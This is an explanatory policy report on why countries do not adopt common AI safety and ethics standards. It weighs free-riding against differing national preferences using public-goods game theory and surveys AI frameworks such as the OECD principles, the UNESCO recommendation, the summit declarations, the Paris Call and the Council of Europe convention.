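# Why countries do not agree on common AI safety and ethical standards: free-riding and differences in national preferences

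## What are AI safety and ethical standards, and what is free-riding?

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are the principles, specifications and laws that guide how people build and use AI systems. Since 2019 governments have agreed on many broad principles but very few binding rules. One common explanation is free-riding. Safe AI benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the burden of making it safe to others. Another explanation is that countries want different standards. The two explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires a few concepts from economics and standard-setting.

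A safety standard is a rule or specification meant to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI systems. An ethical standard is a rule or principle, such as privacy or fairness, about acceptable uses of AI and the treatment of people. A common standard is one that several countries adopt in the same form.

### Principles, technical standards and law

Broad principles state an aim but leave open how to achieve it. The leading example in AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD revised it in 2023 and 2024. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety and accountability. An OECD recommendation has no legal force,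 but it carries a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best to follow it.

Under the safety principle, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. Consumer protection law already establishes how much risk is unreasonable for other products, and the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* leaves governments to decide how far those standards apply to AI. Two governments can therefore adhere to the principle while setting quite different thresholds, which probably helps explain why so many countries sign such texts.

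Technical standards are more specific. Their main publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives guidance on the design, use or performance of products, processes or systems. Developing a standard takes about three years on average, which is a long time in AI.

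For example, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually known as 42001, requires an organisation that follows it to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and have its management review the results. These requirements cover how the organisation is run and don't limit how dangerous a model may be. SIST's Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026 as both a European and a national standard, so 42001 already counts as a common standard.

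Technical standards are voluntary until a regulator writes them into law, and then they are mandatory only where that law applies. Malaysia, for instance, requires makers of household appliances to meet 31 categories of standards that are voluntary elsewhere.

People must follow binding law whether or not they agree with it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and lets authorities fine companies that break the rules. Binding rules may not last, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 presidential order in the United States that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, a requirement that ended when the administration changed.

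World trade rules encourage countries to adopt common technical standards but allow some departures from them. The World Trade Organization's *Technical barriers to trade* describes an agreement that strongly encourages members to base their measures on international standards, but also recognises their right to pursue their own aims, such as protecting health and safety. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, under the agreement's code of practice, standards bodies should start from international standards except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

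### Where safety and ethics overlap

A requirement that people can override or shut down a misbehaving system is clearly a safety standard, while a requirement that a bank's lending model treat applicants equally is clearly an ethical one. The OECD puts fairness and privacy in one principle and safety in another.

The OECD's accountability principle also combines safety and ethics, listing harmful bias, safety, security and privacy among the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise groups security, safety, fairness and transparency as aspects of the trustworthiness of AI systems, and ISO presents the standard to the public as a tool for both ethical and secure AI. The OECD says its principles belong together "as a whole", so a government that wanted only the safety half of such a text could not sign up to that half alone, and its refusal to sign would look like a refusal of safety.

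Other rules belong to both kinds by nature. A ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent prevents misuse and protects those people's dignity. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an opinion piece about the chatbot Grok, calls abusive images of children an easy case because no country protects them as free expression, but argues that the global response still failed. If that is right, countries can agree on what is wrong and still not act together.

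### Public goods, club goods, spillovers and free-riding

Suppose Bob pays for a street light outside his house. His neighbour Sally can use the light without leaving less for Bob, and he has no practical way to stop her. The light is therefore a public good, which is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude anyone. A film in a cinema is a club good. Many people can watch it at once, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket.

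Economists call the benefit to Sally an externality, an effect on someone who took no part in the transaction. Externalities can also be harmful, such as smoke from a factory. Here, "spillover" means the effect of one country's standards on people in other countries.

Free-riding is benefiting from others' standards without bearing the cost of one's own. Sally free-rides, for example, if she enjoys a street light and leaves Bob to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example that fits the street light well, in which the good costs 150 and Bob and Sally each value it at 100. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 25.

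| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob −50, Sally 100 |
| Bob does not pay | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

Sally does better by not paying, whatever Bob does. If Bob pays, she gains 100 instead of 25, and if he doesn't, she gets 0 instead of losing 50. Bob faces the same choice. If both follow their own interest, neither pays and the street stays dark, although each would have gained 25 by sharing the cost. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

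A free-rider problem can exist without any free-riding. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a street that stays dark because nobody pays for lighting, which leaves nothing to free-ride on. This case may be more relevant to AI than one in which some countries contribute and others free-ride. If no country adopted strict safety rules, none could be benefiting from another's effort, yet the incentive to wait for others could still be why the rules are missing. The entry also distinguishes contributions of resources, such as military service, from contributions of restraint, such as limiting pollution. AI safety needs both resources, in the form of money and talent for research, and restraint, in the form of a willingness to hold back a dangerous system.

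People free-ride less than they would if they cared only about their own payoff. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student ends with €20. If one student gives nothing and the rest give everything, that student ends with €28. Contributions usually reach between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group. They fall as the game goes on and rise when players can talk face to face. Experiments on students with €10 at stake are weak evidence of how governments behave, but they are a reason not to treat free-riding as certain.

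For example, if one country requires its AI developers to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, and to withhold any that can, people everywhere are somewhat safer, including those in countries that contributed nothing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect both states and companies to underinvest in safety for this reason. They distinguish between safety itself, from which nobody can be excluded, and the tools that produce it. To preserve a technological advantage, a government might keep a good testing method to itself or share it only with allies, in which case the method would be a club good. Some AI standards may not protect people abroad.

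Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, applies the idea to whole countries, arguing that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride and continue their own programmes. He compares this to a city subway, which people are glad to use but would rather not fund. The comparison is slightly awkward because a subway can use ticket barriers to exclude people who do not pay, whereas a country that lowers the risk of catastrophe cannot exclude other countries from the benefit.

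### Five reasons why countries might not agree

1. Free-riding. A country expects to enjoy the safety that others pay for, so it saves itself the cost of its own standards.
2. A race for advantage. A country cuts safety to gain or keep a lead over others, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma"; the motive is fear of falling behind, where a free-rider only wants to avoid the bill.
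3. Differences in national preferences. A country wants a different standard even when the effects on others and the behaviour of rivals are set aside. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), for example, contrasts Europe's demanding rules with the concern of India and much of the Global South over who gets access to the most advanced models.
4. Distributive conflict. Governments, or groups within one country, struggle over who gains and who pays. All of them may prefer some common standard to none and still hold out for the version that suits them best.
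5. Distrust or lack of verification. A government may like the agreement and refuse it because it cannot check that others comply; as *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns, a state could sign and secretly carry on through classified programmes or private companies.

These causes reinforce one another. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) links a widening lack of trust between countries to export controls and technological blockades, which are part of the race between them. Distrust also encourages people to withhold their contributions. Psychologists have found that some people refuse to contribute even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate being the "sucker" who contributes while everyone else free-rides.

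The mix of reasons countries disagree can also differ from one standard to the next. GCSP sees the major powers beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, despite their other differences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety research gives little competitive edge and that rivals should share it, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. A race between rivals therefore does little to explain why they might not cooperate on such research.

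### Why the diagnosis matters

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards, with border measures against AI services that lack a certificate. Such a penalty discourages free-riding by making it worse to refuse than to pay. If anyone in the street who does not pay for the light is fined 80, Sally is better off paying whatever Bob does. If Bob pays, she gains 25 by paying and only 20 by refusing. If he does not, she loses 50 by paying and 80 by refusing. The same is true for Bob, so both pay. The fine leaves each of them 25 better off than on a dark street, so neither has much reason to object to it.

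If Sally instead likes the dark and values the light at only 30, the fine still makes her pay when Bob pays his half, because she loses 45 by paying and 50 by refusing. She is then 45 worse off than with no light at all. In the first case, the fine led the neighbours to buy a light worth more than it cost, but here they spend 150 on one worth only 130 to them together. Sally cannot opt out of the light either, just as a citizen cannot choose their own level of national defence.

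An observer cannot tell the two Sallys apart, because both refuse to pay. The Sally who values the light at 100 also has a strong reason to claim that she values it at 30. Likewise, a government that wants to avoid the burden of a safety standard can claim that the standard conflicts with its national values, and others will suspect a government that sincerely objects of only trying to avoid that burden.

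A country's refusal to cooperate can give a misleading impression of its motives. According to the Equitable Futures newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), the United States declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by some 30 countries and international organisations. Backing a report costs a government almost nothing, so a wish to save money is a poor explanation. Disagreement with the report's outlook or worry about a technological lead would fit better, but the refusal alone does not show which.

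Philosophers have argued over whether such penalties are just for individuals. Robert Nozick imagined people who throw books into your house and then demand payment, and he argued that refusing to pay is not unfair. His critics describe a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. The benefit exceeds the cost for every villager, the burden is fair, and the fence cannot protect only those who helped build it, so they argue that a villager who refuses to help is unreasonable. A common AI standard could resemble either case, but penalties are much easier to defend if it resembles the fence. That depends partly on whether the countries outside the standard would really gain from it.

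However, sincere disagreement with a standard does not always justify ignoring it. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows coercion to prevent harm to others, even when the person causing the harm is acting on sincere preferences. By the same reasoning, a country with a relaxed view of privacy at home has a stronger claim to be left alone than a country whose relaxed view of safety puts its neighbours at risk.

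## What have countries agreed, and who has stayed out?

International frameworks on AI range from intergovernmental discussion forums to statements of principle, to more specific pledges, to treaties. No treaty limits how dangerous a model may be.

### Forums for talks and evidence

The widest forum is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. Governments that attend take on no obligations. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the UN General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

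The dialogue draws on a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the panel's first report because they thought these would politicise its evidence. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva in July.

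According to the panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. This is why people pay so much attention to these two of the 193 countries. An agreement that included neither would leave out about 90% of that computing power.

The UN Security Council also met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, and the signatories of a later French declaration cited that meeting as groundwork for cooperation. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the request, which is not binding, in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

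The United States and China also talk directly. Their official talks began with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. This is a real but narrow commitment about the use of AI. Neither side can easily check that the other is honouring it, because both keep their nuclear systems secret.

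Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), it would be the first on AI under Trump's administration. At their next meeting, in Washington in late September, they agreed that officials would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits by November and that the governments would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both commitments from the Chinese side. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

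The two governments used different names for the technology in their statements. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI" throughout. More seriously, nobody has defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

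Before a third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The September agreement does not oblige either government to test a model or hold one back. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

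### Principles and summit declarations

In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, adopted the organisation's AI principles. China, India and Russia did not, but they are not OECD members, so their absence is weak evidence of their views. A month later, as members of the G20, a group of the largest economies, all three endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

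All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, including China and Russia. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Parts of the recommendation are quite specific. For example, governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But UNESCO cannot enforce the recommendation, and each government reports on its own progress.

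A series of summits then produced their own declarations. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Both the United States and China signed. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what their companies could build.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to such limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese company.

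The Paris meeting in February 2025 broadened the agenda to include inclusion, sustainability and the gap between rich and poor countries. In the opinion column *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar counts 58 countries that backed the final statement, including France, China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A year later, in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that added digital infrastructure and development to the agenda.

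Nawar argues that Washington rejected the Paris text because it could allow constraints from above, and accepted the New Delhi text because it stayed voluntary. This can be only partly right, because the Paris statement was voluntary too. The American objection must have been to the statement's subject or to what it might lead to.

The United States also leads its own groups. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI. Its declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met that month in Évian, France, and called for AI systems suited to the age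 of their users and for joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. They did not mention the G7's scheme for AI developers to report on their safety practices, although officials had updated it in May.

### Specific pledges without legal force

The military declarations are the most useful to compare because governments have addressed the same subject three times. In The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call for the responsible use of AI in war. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

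None of these texts has legal force. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Reuters after A Coruña that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free. More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have endorsed a separate US declaration on military AI, also from 2023.

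The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the most detailed recent pledge on civilian AI. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training. They also promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

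The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, and omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The wording also differs slightly. Canada's version describes transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

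*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. India, Germany and the EU as a body are also missing from the Dutch list. The signatories set no common limit on risk. They committed to standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country can keep its own. They did agree to work on a common framework for evaluation, but the Paris Call does not yet contain a common standard, only a promise to develop one.

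A second declaration at the Paris Peace Forum that week, on protecting children from AI, attracted far more governments. Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Speakers at the forum argued that children should never be exposed to untested models. The United Arab Emirates signed this declaration but is not on the Paris Call's list.

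### Treaties

China began signing up members for its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier as a platform for countries to innovate together, with headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the founding agreement. Asia Times counts 28 partners, mainly from the Global South, which matches if China is the 29th signatory. The United States is not a member. A founding agreement of this kind is normally binding, but it mostly governs how members run the organisation and need not require them to build AI more safely.

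The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and others signed later. Signatories must ratify the convention before its terms bind them, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

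Parties to the convention must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life. They must assess its risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. These are mostly ethical standards, as this report uses the term. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules directly or take other measures towards the same ends. National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. China and Russia have not signed.

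### Reasons governments give

The American government gives sovereignty and the race with China, often together, as its reasons for refusing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump argues stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that the country in the lead "wins".

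An agreement that slowed China equally should be acceptable to Washington if its concern is the race, but not if its concern is sovereignty. Trump's statements do not show which concern is behind the US position. After the September summit, he said that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

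China's government presents itself as the side willing to cooperate. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", and the former ambassador Cui Tiankai told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing. Beijing complains that Western safety proposals also serve to hold China back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But calling for human control commits Beijing to little until someone proposes a way to check it, and Mills points out that China's own rules focus on domestic content and data and place no international limits on development.

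In Geneva, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their rules. Governments can refuse the same text because they find it too weak or too strong, as Britain and the United States did in Paris in 2025. The British government said the statement was not clear enough in practice about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry.

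Many smaller and poorer states care most about access. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a UN-backed commission that month whose priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. A government with no advanced AI companies has little to restrain, so a text about restraint offers it protection but no technology. China's new organisation appeals to such governments by promising cooperation on innovation.

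Few countries have chosen one camp for good. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Paris Call in November.

### Does membership shrink as obligations harden?

The table below runs roughly from the least to the most binding.

| Framework | What governments accepted | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | An exchange of views | Open to all 193 UN members | None by rule |
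| OECD principles (2019) | Broad principles, as a political commitment | 42 at adoption | China, India, Russia |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Broad principles and some specific ethical rules | 193 | United States |
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Joint study of severe risks | 28 and the EU | Russia |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Broad principles on inclusion and sustainability | 58 | United States, United Kingdom |
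| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Voluntary cooperation on access and development | 86 | Neither the United States nor China |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Work towards shared risk thresholds | 27 and the EU | China |
| A Coruña military declaration (2026) | Twenty principles for AI in war | 35 | United States, China |
| Paris Call (2026) | Shared evaluation methods and incident reporting | 9 by 10 November | United States, China, EU |
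| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Legal duties on human rights, once ratified | 9 and the EU on the first day | China, Russia |

The totals are poor evidence that the answer is yes, even though the largest are near the top and the smallest near the bottom, because they partly reflect who was invited. Bletchley had 28 national signatories largely because the British government kept the summit small, not because other governments objected to studying risks.

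Comparisons within one series are fairer. The military declarations fell from more than 60 signatories to 35 as their content became more concrete. The AI summit declarations rose from 28 countries to 86 as their subject shifted from catastrophic risks to access and development. Both patterns fit the idea that governments avoid texts that might restrain them. However, the summit numbers also grew partly because more countries were invited, and the shift in subject gave poorer countries more reason to sign.

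The Council of Europe convention is the clearest exception. If the EU's signature counts for its 27 members, the convention covered 36 states on its first day, four times as many as the Paris Call, even though only the convention creates legal duties. Its exemptions for defence and national security, and the choice it gives governments over how to cover private companies, probably explain much of this. Many signatories also had similar protections in their own law, so they had to change little. The EU's AI Act, which binds all 27 members, is another exception, though it depends on shared institutions that no wider group of countries has.

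UNESCO's recommendation is a different kind of exception. Its rule against mass surveillance is specific, yet no member refused it, probably because nobody enforces it. Neither of the two Paris declarations of November 2026 has legal force, but dozens of governments accepted the one on children and only nine had signed the one on advanced models. The text on children won that support even though its rule keeping untested models away from children is strict on its face. Countries seem to care less about a text's legal form than about whether it would restrain the systems they most want to build.

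The American record is hard to interpret because the government changed in January 2025. Under Biden, the United States signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and the Council of Europe's treaty. Under Trump, it refused to sign in Paris and A Coruña and voted against the UN's scientific panel. A test based on American signatures therefore could not separate the effect of harder obligations from that of the election.

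China has had the same leader throughout, so a change of leader can't explain why it signed some texts and not others. It signed the Bletchley declaration but not the more specific text in Seoul six months later. It endorsed the first declaration on military AI but neither of the two that followed. It signed the broad statements in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi, but not the Paris Call. These few cases fit a pattern of signing general texts and declining specific ones, but they don't show the reason for it. China may have objected to the obligations or to the rivals who wrote them.

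## Which AI standards protect other countries, and which mainly protect a country's own people?

A country can free-ride on another's AI standard only if the standard benefits people beyond the country that adopts it. Suppose Canada alone makes employers check their hiring software for racial bias. Job applicants in Canada benefit, but applicants in Kenya are as likely as before to be screened by biased software, so Kenya has nothing to free-ride on. But if a Canadian laboratory works out how to stop AI models from deceiving their users and publishes the method, developers in Kenya can use it without paying.

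A low risk of worldwide catastrophe from AI is a global public good. Chinese and Western AI scientists wanted that result when they met in Venice, and Gardels titled an article about the meeting *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. But standards are only a means to that result, and the slogan obscures the fact that some standards protect people in other countries far more than others do.

Rodrik (2020), in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, sees a strong case for global rules only for public goods, such as a stable climate, and for "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which benefit one country only by harming others, as a pure tax haven does. Almost any policy affects foreigners a little, and he does not think that is enough to justify global rules. He gives the example of speed limits, which change how much fuel a country burns and therefore the world price of oil. A country that attracted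 AI developers by exempting them from safety rules would resemble a tax haven, except that it would also endanger itself.

Rodrik puts most other economic policies in neither group, because the harm they do falls mainly on the country that adopts them. Lax American financial regulation before 2008 hurt the whole world, but it hurt the United States first, and regulators with a better sense of the national interest would have avoided it. Whether an AI standard mainly protects other countries therefore depends on how large its effects abroad are compared with its effects at home.

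### What is public about AI safety?

Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems and the tools for testing them. Copying a testing tool doesn't use it up, but somebody has to make and maintain it. The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. It becomes more valuable as more people contribute, though most of the expertise is in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer includes rules for governing AI and procedures for responding to incidents. One country can adopt another's procedure without weakening it, but an expert who runs it for one government is not available to another. A poor country may therefore have access to a safety protocol but lack the experts to carry it out.

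They use "AI safety" broadly enough to include bias and privacy violations, which are matters for ethical standards. This makes the slogan less accurate, because a country can protect its own citizens from bias without protecting people in other countries.

Safety work can also make AI more powerful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work is fairly easy to separate from capability, such as monitoring for harmful content, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. Work like making systems more reliable or finding ways to supervise very capable ones is hard to separate. The boundary is not firm, as they use interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to illustrate the paradox but later list interpretability tools among those that could credibly be separated from capability.

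*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves performance as well as safety. If a country publishes a method like this, people abroad get safer AI, but rival developers also get more capable AI. The publishing country gains from the safer AI but may lose from its rivals' progress. The overlap between safety and performance also makes "safety-washing" possible, in which developers present capabilities work as safety work.

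Countries can share some safety tools while revealing very little. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share two kinds of AI work with similarly low risk: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and protocols that codify what everyone already knows. They are more cautious about evaluations, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain sensitive information.

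Blomquist and colleagues also worry about treating safety as a shared good. If everyone is responsible for it, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may escape their share of the blame. Companies may also invest less in safety if others expect them to give away the results. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their development, as many feared limits on carbon emissions would. Climate negotiators responded to that fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but take on different burdens.

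These worries about who should pay are serious, but safety can still be a public good. Clean air is a public good for a whole town even if one factory should pay the full cost of cleaning it. To keep responsibility clear, Blomquist and colleagues suggest a "local first" approach, in which countries build national and regional rules before global ones. Nuclear safety developed this way. The accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements within the United States before it contributed to international standards.

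### How do countries' efforts combine?

Some public goods need contributions from every country, while others need only one country's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for combining contributions. Under the summation rule, the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Under best-shot it is the largest contribution, and under weakest-link it is the smallest.

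Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 5 and 1. They get 11 units of protection if their efforts add up, 5 if only the largest effort counts (best shot) and 1 if only the smallest counts (weakest link). The table also shows what happens if one country adds four units of effort.

| Efforts | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 9, 5 and 1 (a leading country adds 4) | 15 | 9 | 1 |
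| 5, 5 and 5 (the lagging country adds 4) | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Under summation, extra effort counts the same whichever country makes it. Under best shot, extra effort is wasted unless it raises the highest contribution, and under weakest link, unless it raises the lowest. The rule also affects how tempted countries are to leave the effort to others.

The economist Scott Barrett applies these rules to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases follows the summation rule, because a tonne of emissions does the same harm wherever it comes from. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good. An American charity paid for the research behind both main vaccines, and people now use them around the world.

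Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good. The smallpox campaign cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Much of that saving came from ending vaccination, which no country could safely do until every country had eliminated the disease.

Barrett's later work adds mutual restraint, in which countries contribute by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his examples, which include not using nuclear weapons and not testing them. Countries' contributions can combine like a weakest link, if one violation ruins the result for everybody, or like a sum, if each violation adds some harm. In either case, a rich country cannot supply the restraint that another country fails to show, whereas it can supply a vaccine that its neighbours failed to invent.

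AI safety includes goods of every kind. Blomquist and colleagues classify joint development of safety-assessment standards as a sum, basic monitoring wherever people develop or use AI as a weakest link, and a breakthrough in proving that systems behave as intended as a best shot. AI Impacts adds a case of mutual restraint, in which governments build superintelligent AI and none should use it to capture the benefits for its own country or allies.

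### Which standards have large spillovers?

The table sorts common kinds of AI standard by how much one country's standard helps people elsewhere.

| Standard | Benefit to other countries | How efforts combine | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Large | Best shot for discovery, weakest link for use | It may also help rivals build stronger AI |
| Safeguards on openly released models | Large | Mutual restraint, close to a weakest link | Restrictions also deprive people abroad of useful models |
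| Protection against biological misuse | Large | Weakest link | How much help from a model is too much |
| Protection against cyber misuse | Large for shared software, smaller for a country's own networks | Best shot for repairs, weakest link for attack tools | The same abilities serve attackers and defenders |
| Incident reporting | Large if countries share the reports | Mostly a sum | What counts as an incident |
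| Privacy | Small | Each country mostly protects its own people | Harms from exported products |
| Bias in hiring tools | Small | Each country mostly protects its own people | Harms from exported products |
| Facial recognition | Small | Each country mostly protects its own people | Whether human rights are a global public good |
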